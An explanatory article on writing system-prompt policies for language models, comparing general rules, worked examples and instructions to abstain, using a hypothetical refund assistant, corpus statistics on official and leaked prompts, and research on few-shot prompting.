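# Writing prompt policies for language models: short rules, worked examples and instructions about uncertainty

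## What a prompt policy is and what real ones contain

A prompt policy is the set of standing instructions that governs how a language model behaves across many requests. A language model is a program that continues text. A company that builds a product on one, such as a shopping assistant or a coding tool, writes the policy once and attaches it to every conversation. The policy usually goes in the system prompt, the text that the operator gives the model before any user message. Policies range in length from one sentence to tens of thousands of words.

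### How the text reaches the model

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a popular software library for running open models, explains how a conversation is formatted for a model. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. A template joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and inserts special markers where each role begins. In the guide's example, the system message tells the model to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there with a reply in pirate talk.

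The model receives the system prompt and the user's question in the same stream, distinguished only by position and markers. It gives the system prompt special weight because it was trained to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. Text inside a web page or a tool's output has no authority by default. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the developer's instructions "developer" messages, but in ordinary use "system prompt" covers both. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document, so an instruction in a system prompt strongly influences the model but does not guarantee that it will comply.

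Training, by contrast, adjusts the numerical weights inside the model, and the change persists wherever the model runs. A system prompt leaves the weights alone and has an effect only while it is part of the input, so the application has to supply it for each new conversation, but its author can rewrite it in an afternoon. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the apps for Claude, the company's assistant, use such a text at the start of every conversation, and that updates to it do not apply to the interface through which other firms' software calls the model. Those firms therefore write their own. The text can change quickly under a single model name. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) prints three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October version added a section on doses of children's medicines, and the November version added a paragraph on users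 who ask for help deciding how to vote.

The author writes all this before the requests arrive. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from public software code. The program filled in the question or task at run time in 70% of the prompts that included one, and it filled in supporting material 94% of the time. In a public chatbot, the text added at run time can be anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes many rare situations that appear only at scale, and compares the company's rulebook to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. OpenAI also warns against relying only on general principles, arguing that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete procedure for deciding what to do.

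### Rules, worked examples and abstention

A rule is an instruction stated in words, general or specific, without a worked case. A worked example (also called a shot or a demonstration) is a sample input together with the desired output, placed in the prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains both. A long rule forbids drawing well-known characters. It is followed by an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, and the model's reply identifies the character as Sonic, declines that one design in a sentence and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports entering the parent's request and getting the sample reply back almost word for word, including the axolotl. This was a single trial with the exact input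 from the prompt, but it suggests that a model can copy the details of a worked example as well as the principle its author meant to convey.

An example catalogue is a prompt that relies on many worked examples to convey the desired behaviour. How many rules or examples a model needs depends partly on the model. Some old instructions are redundant for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI gives an example from its rulebook, which used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations before stating an answer. Newer models learn to do this in training.

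Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "unknown", instead of guessing. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 tells Claude to say it doesn't know when asked about prices or message limits, and to point to the support site. Such rules aim to prevent unsupported claims, which are claims with no evidence in the supplied documents, data or tool results. But every abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers. An abstention is unneeded if the model would have answered the question correctly.

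### One refund assistant, three policies

A hypothetical shop has an assistant that answers refund questions. The application gives the assistant the shop's policy documents and the customer's account data (orders, deliveries and payments) with each question. One author might write five general rules.

> 1. Answer from the policy documents and the customer's account data, never from what other shops do.
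> 2. Check the item, the delivery date and the payment record before stating that a refund is due.
> 3. If the documents and the account data do not answer the question, answer "unknown" and name what is missing.
> 4. Do not promise an amount or date that the account does not show.
> 5. Pass the case to a staff member if the customer disputes the record or asks for an exception.

Another author might write a catalogue of perhaps forty question-and-answer pairs, including these three. Each input has to include the records as well as the question, or the example won't show where the answer came from.

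| Question and records | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| "Can I send the kettle back?" Delivered 12 days ago, unopened; the policy allows 30 days for unopened goods. | "Yes. You have 18 days left to return it unopened." |
| "Where is my money?" The account shows a £40 refund issued yesterday; the policy allows banks five working days. | "We issued £40 yesterday. Your bank may take up to five working days to show it." |
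| "This lamp was a present from my aunt. Can I get the money back?" No such order on the account. | "I can't tell without the order number. Could you ask your aunt for it?" |

A third policy might have no design at all, because staff added a line each time the assistant got something wrong.

> - Do NOT say that sale items are non-refundable.
> - Never write "your refund is on its way" unless the account shows a payment.
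> - If the customer paid by gift card, refund the gift card.
> - IMPORTANT: the Christmas return period ends on 31 January.

Suppose a customer who bought three pans as a set wants to return one of them. None of the patches applies. The closest pair in the catalogue is the one about the kettle, and a model that relies on it may approve the return but get the amount wrong. The general rules at least direct the model to the documents and give it another option if the documents don't cover sets. But the third rule leaves the model to judge when a question counts as settled, whereas the lamp example shows this in two lines. These are inferences from the wording, and only tests on a particular model could confirm them. A finished refund policy would need such tests.

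Deployed prompts contain lines like those in the patch list. Claude's prompt for Opus 5 directs people with eating disorders to one helpline instead of another, which is permanently disconnected. It also bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic had dropped this ban in April, presumably because the new model no longer overused the words. Anthropic had restored it by July, in the first prompt for Opus 5. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the line a "hot fix" and guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late.

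### What deployed prompts look like in bulk

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) has the largest count of system prompts from commercial products. Its dataset, merged from four community collections in June and July 2026, contains 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or about 370 after allowing for near-duplicates. Only 31 of the prompts are official, all of them from Anthropic. Outsiders extracted or reconstructed the other 376, and nobody outside the vendors can check whether those are complete or accurate.

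| Type of product | Prompts | Mean words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 |

The standard deviation exceeds the mean in every group except the smallest. A few very large files pull the averages up, so the typical prompt is shorter than the averages in the table. The refund assistant would belong with the narrow assistants.

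Most of the text covers tools and protocol, such as how to call a search function, edit a file or lay out a request. Patsakis and colleagues used a simple program to sort each paragraph by its vocabulary, and it put 58% of the classified words in this group. Formatting and style took 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, and safety policy 5.4%. When they checked 48 blocks of text, the program had sorted 35 correctly, but only four of six in both the tool group and the safety group. The check was small, with six blocks per group, and its scoring was also automatic. The ranking is probably right, since tools would still lead if a third of their words belonged under safety, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

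Instructions about accuracy are scarce even among emphatic lines. The corpus has 4,725 lines with markers such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concern the use of tools, 478 the safety of files and code, 468 formatting, 229 accuracy or hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), and 56 harmful content. At least 2,291 emphatic lines fall outside the paper's nine categories, so the true count for accuracy could be higher. A separate tally of lines about refusing or being unable to help shows a similar pattern, with 20 mentioning uncertainty and 220 mentioning safety, though 1,998 were left unsorted. As far as word counts can show, vendors write little in their prompts about when the model should admit that it does not know.

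Published prompts differ from leaked ones in length and content. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's official text with a leaked version for five Claude models. The official prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the official words and 8.9% of the leaked words, while tools and protocol make up 17.1% and 57.2%. In four of the pairs, the leaked file reproduces between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences. In the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, it reproduces only 38%, so that leak is in some doubt. A gap in this direction is expected, because Anthropic states that it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and leaves other versions unpublished. Willison had already noted that the published prompts also omit descriptions of the tools. The estimate of the gap's size still depends on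 the leaks and covers only one vendor.

The corpus also shows prompts changing quickly. From one official release to the next, Claude's Sonnet prompts had an average of 1,319 words added or removed (across 12 releases), and its Opus prompts had 1,424 (across nine), counting a replaced word twice. The net change was much smaller, at 362 and 585 words, so much of the change is rewriting. Leaked Claude prompts from a similar period differ by an average of 15,049 words from one to the next, more than ten times as much. Patsakis and colleagues interpret this as instability in the leaks, which seems right, because one leaker may capture the tool descriptions and the next may miss them.

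Text that changes this often also goes stale. Patsakis and colleagues counted web addresses, dates, version numbers and model names, all of which can go out of date unnoticed. One leaked Anthropic prompt of 34,900 words has 922 of them, although 753 are repeats of 15 model names. They also found 286 files that contain requests for both brevity and thoroughness somewhere in the text, which may be worth checking for contradictions. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls the general condition "prompt debt", which includes phrasings whose purpose no one remembers. Users can mistake the effects of an old prompt for a fault in the model. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude could not manage the simplest copyediting. The user had pasted in an old ChatGPT system prompt that made Claude say almost nothing.

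These very long prompts do not represent everything developers write. In the public code that Basmov and colleagues studied, the average prompt has about seven blocks of instruction and 2.28 constraints. About 27% of prompts have no constraints, nearly 14% have five or more, and the maximum is 155. This sample of public Python code contains no leaked prompts, but it is also skewed, because it leaves out closed commercial products. Prompts outside the leaks also grow over time. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents in 1,867 software projects, found that the number of instructions more than triples over a file's life. Vendors sometimes shorten their prompts, as when Anthropic replaced a paragraph on how many searches to run with one sentence.

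Anyone writing the refund assistant's policy must decide three things: whether to state general rules or show many worked examples, how to instruct the model to check its claims and answer "unknown" where support is missing, and whether to add a rule for every mistake the assistant makes. A corpus that records wording but not behaviour cannot settle these choices.

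## What models learn from worked examples, and when examples hurt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the case for an example catalogue depends on it. To choose between rules and examples, an author needs to know what a model learns from an example and whether a sentence of instruction would teach the same thing in fewer words.

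### From examples to an answer

The refund assistant's application sends the model the catalogue of forty questions with their records and answers, then a new customer's question and records, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In training, the model learned to continue all kinds of text, and text that has followed a pattern forty times usually follows it again. The model therefore gives a high probability to replies that fit the pattern, and writes one of them.

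The pairs about the kettle, the late payment and the lamp let a model infer several things their author never wrote down. Each reply is short and opens with the answer. It quotes a number of days or an amount when the records have one. When the order is missing, the reply asks for the single fact that would settle the case, without apologizing. In a sorting task, where each message gets one label from a fixed set, the examples also show which labels exist and how to spell them.

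The prompt doesn't show which of these patterns the author intended. If thirty of the forty customers get their money back, approval looks like part of the pattern too. If the last few cases are refusals, the model may lean towards refusing. It may also reuse a detail, as Claude did when it repeated the skateboarding axolotl from its system prompt.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this kind of drift in a small side experiment. They asked Phi-3.5 mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to label online comments True or False for toxicity. The correct label was False for 89.2% of the comments, but the examples in the prompt were half True and half False. When there was no system prompt, the model's answers moved towards an even split as the number of examples increased, because it had learned the proportions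 of the sample along with the task.

### From GPT-3 to hundreds of examples

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made few-shot prompting famous in 2020 with GPT-3. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 competed on a range of language benchmarks with models trained separately for each task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) describes the research that followed. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that the choice and order of examples could change results enough to reverse an experiment's conclusion. GPT-3 favoured the most common label among the examples and the labels nearest the end of the list. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30% in some models.

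In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on several classification tasks barely fell. The models seemed to take the format, the kind of input and the list of labels from the examples, but rely on their training to connect each input to its label. But models can also learn new connections when they see enough examples. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples, which its long context window made possible. Performance improved on many tasks, and the model could learn labels that contradicted its training.

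GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. The models in today's products are also trained to follow instructions, which changes how much examples help. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, compared the two kinds. Base models improved substantially with examples, in some cases by more than ten points, while instruction-trained models gained little, often within the noise of the experiment, and some got slightly worse. Going from four examples to eight brought no consistent benefit.

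### One sentence of instruction against sixteen examples

Output format is what examples convey most reliably, and it is also the easiest thing to state in a rule. In the experiment with Phi-3.5 mini, almost none of the model's replies were a usable True or False when it had no system prompt and no examples. Two or four examples made many of them usable. A system prompt that told the model to answer only True or False made nearly all of them usable without examples, and adding examples to that prompt left accuracy about the same. The experiment tested one old, small model on one dataset, but Desai and colleagues relied on it when they chose to run their 56 benchmarks with instructions and no examples.

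A larger test suggests the same thing, though it was designed to answer a different question. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether "chain-of-thought" examples, which show the working as well as the answer, still help with arithmetic. They tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 school word problems. They picked examples at random from the dataset's training problems and averaged ten runs. Every solution in the dataset ends with four hash signs and the answer, and in one version of the test a program counted any response without the hash signs as wrong. Some prompts also included an instruction describing this format.

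| Examples in prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, examples only | Qwen2.5-7B, with format instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, examples only | Llama 3.1 8B, with format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 83.3% | 10.6% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 83.4% | 51.6% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 82.5% | 72.9% | 79.7% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 82.5% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

Qwen needed sixteen examples to learn a convention that one instruction conveyed. It could already do the sums. With a single example and no format instruction, it scored 86.9% when the experimenters asked it afterwards for the bare number. A reader who looked only at the left-hand column would wrongly conclude that examples greatly improve arithmetic.

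Two of the three models did worse on the arithmetic itself with examples from the dataset than with no examples. The next table gives the best score for each kind of prompt, across all numbers of examples and methods of reading off the answer.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
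| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Examples it wrote after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, lost almost ten points when it was given human solutions as examples. Most of the loss disappeared when the examples were its own solutions to the training problems. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the harm to distraction, because a model that already reasons well has to imitate an unfamiliar style while it works. The recovery with self-written examples supports this explanation. But they overstate Qwen's loss. They write that dataset examples took Qwen no higher than 83.4%, but their table has scores up to 87.6%, so the loss is about one point, not five.

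Llama, the model with the least training in reasoning, gained 13 points from the dataset's examples and 14 from a five-word instruction. Its best result in the table came from sixteen examples it had written itself, so examples could still help the weakest reasoner. Three small models, all from 2024, are only weak evidence for the trend claimed in the paper's title.

### Copying from a problem that looks the same

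The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, warned that worked examples could lower the model's scores and evaluated it without them. One possible explanation was that the usual examples were poor, because people had written them for weaker models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by using very good examples. They searched a collection of 114,000 long solutions by R1 for those whose questions most resembled the target question, and put one or more into the prompt. They tested five small open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

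Accuracy fell for every model, and fell further as examples were added. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, it fell by 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three. AIME has only 30 problems, so its larger figures are also noisier, but the direction was the same on both tests. Two of the models had originally learned to reason from R1's solutions, so the style of the examples is unlikely to be the cause of these losses.

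Wang and colleagues examined individual failures and found that models treated similar questions as the same question. In one case, the target problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The example used the same digits but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The model carried this over and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each sum to 18.

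The model's conclusion is correct, although the paper presents it as a mistake. A number is divisible by 11 when the sum of the digits in its odd positions and the sum of those in its even positions differ by a multiple of 11. The eight digits here add up to 36, so the two sums must differ by an even amount, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits from this set add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model's error was to copy this figure from the example without deriving it, a habit that will fail on any similar problem where the figure is different.

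In another case, the model did end up with a wrong constraint. The problem was to choose chairs from a row of sixteen so that no chosen chair has chosen neighbours on both sides. The example solved a seating puzzle by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. A person would use the same method and see that the forbidden patterns are now three chairs long. The model skipped the listing and kept the example's constraint, ruling out any two adjacent chairs.

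As a remedy, *From Harm to Help* proposes removing the example before the model answers. In the simple version, the model reasons with the example in view, then answers from only the question and its reasoning. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one example but worse than a prompt with none. In the fuller version, Insight-to-Solve, the model compares the example with the new question, writes instructions on which techniques carry over, and then solves the new question using only those instructions. With this method, GPT-4.1 rose from 34% to 48% on AIME, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained 2.7 points. The extra steps also give the model more computation per question, which often helps by itself, but the method beat other ways of using extra computation too.

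How far this applies to a prompt policy is uncertain. Retrieving the most similar question selects for the surface resemblance that leads to copying, and the solutions were long chains of mathematics, while the refund assistant's examples are two lines each. But the case of the customer with one pan out of a set of three is comparable, because the kettle example is the nearest match and the model could copy "18 days left" from it.

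### Sorting text, where examples still help

The results for examples are much better when the task is to label text. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested twelve open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on Ukrainian news articles and court cases. Ten gave usable answers. When these models sorted the articles into seven topics, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points, and nine of the ten improved. When they predicted which of seven outcomes a court case had, the average gain was 3.4 points.

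Some of the gain on news may again come from learning the answer format. Mistral 7B's score rose from 6.9% to 54.4%. Random guessing among seven topics would score about 14%, so the first figure suggests that the model was failing to give answers in the expected form. The gain on court cases may be small because Ovcharov cut each example to 300 characters to fit the smaller models, when the decisions typically run to 5,000 to 30,000 characters.

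Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that got worse on both tasks when given examples. Its accuracy on news fell from 58.3% to 55.9%. When Ovcharov blocked the model's attention to the examples, so that they stayed in the prompt but could not inform the final answer, accuracy rose to 59.3%. Ovcharov treats this as proof that the examples were harmful. But the test had 204 articles, so those percentages correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers, and the initial drop isn't statistically significant.

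Ovcharov's more useful contribution is a control for prompt length. A model's internal state changes a lot when examples are present, and researchers had supposed that this disturbance is how examples do damage. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length, which produced much of the same change (79% of it in Llama 3.3 70B). After subtracting this effect of length, the models whose internal state responded most to the content of the examples gained most from them. The correlation across ten models was 0.65, which is only suggestive, and one model accounts for a good part of it.

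Dwivedi and Soni varied the number of examples they gave five models, which had to sort 200 English news articles into four topics. They scored the models with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
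| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The best number of examples ranges from zero to eight, and model size doesn't predict it. Two features of the study's design probably exaggerate how much scores change with the number of examples. The examples always appeared in order of topic, the arrangement most likely to trigger the order effects that Zhao and Lu had described. And with fewer than four examples, at least one of the four topics has no example, so a model that favours the labels it has seen will neglect the rest. This fits Llama 3.3 70B, which scores worst with two examples and partly recovers with five, but it can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B scores best with two. Scoring errors can also distort the results. Dwivedi and Soni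 first used a scoring program that missed labels inside longer sentences, and correcting it raised some of Llama 3.3 70B's scores by as much as 206%.

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues at Siemens found a similar limit in *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025). They had language models sort software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe how well it must do it. As they gradually added relevant examples, some models got worse after a certain number. Using the best number for each model beat the previous best result on the task by 1%. The number of examples is therefore worth tuning, because adding another can hurt even when it is relevant.

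The position of the examples also matters. In *LLM Shots*, Halil, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried 25 ways of dividing examples between the system prompt and the user's message, with twelve models and four sets of questions. Two to four examples usually worked best, with everything except the question in the system prompt, where a policy author would put the examples anyway. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the team recommends using no examples. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o-mini answered "False" to everything when all the text was in the system prompt, even though some of the examples had the answer "True". Placement had a statistically significant effect in about 40% of the comparisons, and the team advises testing case by case.

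### When a program writes the prompt

Hand-written prompts are an unfair way to compare rules with examples, because the author may be better at writing rules than at picking examples, or the reverse. Prompt optimisers reduce this problem. These programs propose many versions of a prompt, score each on questions with known answers, and keep the best.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan et al., Google, 2024) compared optimisers that rewrite instructions with optimisers that select examples, and selecting examples worked better. Even a random search over sets of examples, attached to a plain starting instruction, beat the most advanced instruction optimisers of the time. The examples came from the model's own correct answers, which fits the later finding that Mathstral did better with its own solutions than with human ones. Optimising instructions and examples together worked better than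 optimising either alone.

A year later, in 2025, Agrawal and colleagues got the opposite result with GEPA. This method has a model read the records of its own attempts, describe what went wrong, and revise the instructions. It then keeps several of the best versions and repeats the process. GEPA's prompts contain instructions but no examples, and they outscored those of MIPROv2, a leading optimiser that tunes instructions and examples together, while being much shorter.

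Both results can be true, because models had become better at following long instructions between the two studies, and the instructions were different. Earlier optimisers mostly searched for a better phrasing of a short request, which adds no new information about the task. GEPA's instructions can run to paragraphs of specific lessons, each drawn from a case. So the 2025 comparison was between showing the model some cases and giving it lessons that another run of a model had drawn from many.

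*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another program of this type. It begins with an empty rulebook and works through labelled cases in batches. When a rule gives the wrong label, the program adds an exception, and when no rule covers a case, it drafts a new one. One learned rule for hospital notes predicts readmission when a cancer patient goes home with the disease still unstable, except where the patient is stable and has not started treatment. On that task, the F1 score was 0.597 with the rulebook and 0.517 with a prompt that only asked the model to reason. This is evidence that cases can be turned into useful rules, but it doesn't show that rules work better than cases, because the rules have examples attached and the comparison has no prompt made of examples alone.

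### What the vendors advise

Anthropic and Google encourage examples more than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends a few examples that are close to the real use and varied enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. It also recommends putting each one in labelled tags to separate it from the instructions. According to the guide, examples also work when the model reasons before answering, if each gives a problem, the method and the expected answer. For the reasoning itself, however, Anthropic prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" to a hand-written plan.

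In 2025, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advised developers to try a prompt without examples first, and to add a few only if the output had complicated requirements. It warned that examples that don't quite match the instructions can make results worse. Google's guide to Gemini recommended that year that prompts always include examples, but cautioned that too many can lead the model to imitate them too closely.

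None of the companies published test results with this advice, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from differences between models and how much from differences between tasks. Anthropic recommends examples mainly for format and tone, while OpenAI was writing about problems that its models had to reason through. The experiments broadly support both companies on these points. Model families may also differ, since Halil and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best with no examples, while most of the other models they tested did best with two to four. Those models have since been replaced, and their successors need to be tested separately.

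### How many examples a sentence is worth

The comparisons so far depend on the particular sentence and examples used. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the value of a written description by counting how many extra examples a model would need in its place to make errors of the same size. If a description plus four examples does as well as fourteen examples alone, the description is worth ten examples.

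Their main experiment uses a guessing game with numbers, because there the best possible answer is known. A hidden average lies somewhere in the hundreds. The examples are numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next one. The description is a sentence saying that the average came from a normal distribution with, say, a mean of 510 and a standard deviation of 10. A statistician would combine the two sources by weighting each according to its precision:

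> best guess = (c × described mean + n × average of the examples) ÷ (c + n)

Here n is the number of examples, and c is the number of examples that would be as precise as the description. In this case c is 60² ÷ 10², or 36. If four examples average 560, the best guess is (36 × 510 + 4 × 560) ÷ 40 = 515, which is close to the description's 510. The next table shows how much the models used a description this precise.

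| Predictor | Worth of the description, without reasoning | Worth of the description, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal statistician | 34.6 examples | 34.6 examples |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 |

All the models gave the examples more weight than a sentence that deserved far more when they answered immediately, but most combined the two almost perfectly when they reasoned first. One exception was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies even with reasoning. The result qualifies the more negative findings about examples and reasoning models, which came from small models of 2025 working on competition mathematics. It also suggests that a fast model with reasoning switched off may follow an example in its policy over a rule when the two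 conflict.

Nguyen and colleagues then made the description wrong 10% of the time and told the models so. This reduced the description's worth to the ideal statistician from 34.6 examples to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but without it the description was worth about one example to them.

The steep fall occurs because a predictor with no examples can't check whether the description is right, so the best it can do is follow it part of the way. The paper works this out for a task with d separate features to learn. If the description is right with probability p, following it part of the way leaves at least a share 1 − p² of the original uncertainty, however detailed the description is. Each of the first few examples settles roughly one feature, so t examples leave a share 1 − t/d. The two shares are equal when t = p²d, which is about four examples for five features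 and p = 0.9. The same description would be worth 106 examples if it were certain to be right and very precise. Examples make the doubtful description more useful by showing whether it applies. After 100 examples, it is worth another 83.5.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction which may be wrong should come with examples. That advice needs care in a prompt policy, because the same person writes the rules and the examples, often on the same day, whereas the examples in the guessing game are always genuine. If the shop changes its Christmas return period, a worked example with the old date is as wrong as the rule, and it may be harder to find.

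A related, more directly useful calculation shows that a description covering only some features of a task becomes more valuable as examples accumulate, because the examples fill in the rest. A precise description of three features out of five is worth 3.2 examples at the start and 44 after a hundred examples. So it makes sense to state whatever can be stated exactly and use examples for the rest. This is still a theory about numbers, and nobody has measured the precision of an instruction like "keep the tone friendly", which is presumably low.

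### Choosing examples that rule something out

How many examples the remainder takes depends on how much they differ. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning resembles a statistician's updating of beliefs, and the idea gives a test for whether an example is doing any work. Imagine that a model reading the refund catalogue has two candidate rules: the shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days (A), or it refunds any goods within 30 days (B). Each example changes the odds between them:

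> new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the example under A ÷ probability of the example under B)

Both rules allow a refund for the unopened kettle, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Ten more examples like it wouldn't change them either. A refused refund for an opened toaster returned after five days is expected under A and almost impossible under B, so one such example is enough to decide between the rules.

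*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to complete pairs, such as a country and its sport or a company and a person connected with it, for a country or company that had not appeared in the prompt. One pool of ten examples fitted several possible rules, while the other pointed to a single rule. The prompt and the number of examples were otherwise the same. The examples that pointed to one rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Adding more examples is therefore a poor way to fix a set whose examples are all alike.

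Someone writing the refund policy can apply this to each pair. The kettle example repeats a 30-day limit that the policy documents already state and gives the model a figure to copy, so the writer should cut it or replace it with the refused toaster. The lamp example is more useful. A rule can tell the model to name what is missing, but "I can't tell without the order number. Could you ask your aunt for it?" also shows how short and warm the reply should be, which would take several sentences to describe and still leave room for error. If most of the examples are approvals, the set needs some refusals mixed in among them, not grouped at the end. A small model that answers immediately may need a few such pairs to produce a usable format. A strong reasoning model may need only the lamp example, and the writer can find out by running the same customer questions with and without it.

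## How general or specific a rule should be

Rules vary in how much they leave the model to decide, from almost everything to almost nothing. "Be accurate" applies to every sentence the refund assistant writes, but the assistant still has to work out what accuracy requires in each one. "Never write more than one line of comment" leaves so little to decide that a model can obey it without understanding the code. Decision rules fall between these extremes because they pair a condition with an action, as in "search again only if a required fact is missing".

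### From a value to a fixed command

| Level | Instruction | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Be accurate" | Which claims matter, how sure is sure enough, what to do about a doubtful claim, when to stop checking |
| Decision rule | "Search again only if a required fact is missing" | Which facts the answer requires, and whether the results contain them |
| Fixed command | "Never write more than one line of comment" | Whether the text is a comment and whether it runs past one line |

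Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant whether a refund includes the delivery charge, and the shop's policy is to refund delivery only for faulty goods. A model told only to "be accurate" must notice that the answer depends on whether the goods are faulty, see that the customer hasn't said, and choose between asking, guessing and explaining both cases. With a decision rule such as "If a charge depends on a fact the customer has not given, ask for that fact", the model still has to recognise the situation, but it no longer has to choose a response. A fixed command such as "never offer to refund delivery" requires no judgement, but it produces a wrong answer when the goods are faulty.

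All three versions require judgement. With a fixed command, the writer judges every case in advance, without seeing any of them. Stating a value leaves the judgement to the model, which has the details of the case but may lack information about what the shop wants.

A rule's strictness is separate from its specificity. "Never mislead a customer" is absolute but very general, while "replies usually run to two sentences" is specific but allows exceptions. Prompt writers often try to make a rule firmer by using capital letters when the problem is a missing condition.

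### One rule about code comments, before and after

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives an old and a new version of a rule from the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The old version told the model to "default to writing no comments", limited any comment to one short line, and banned docstrings (descriptions attached to functions) longer than one paragraph.

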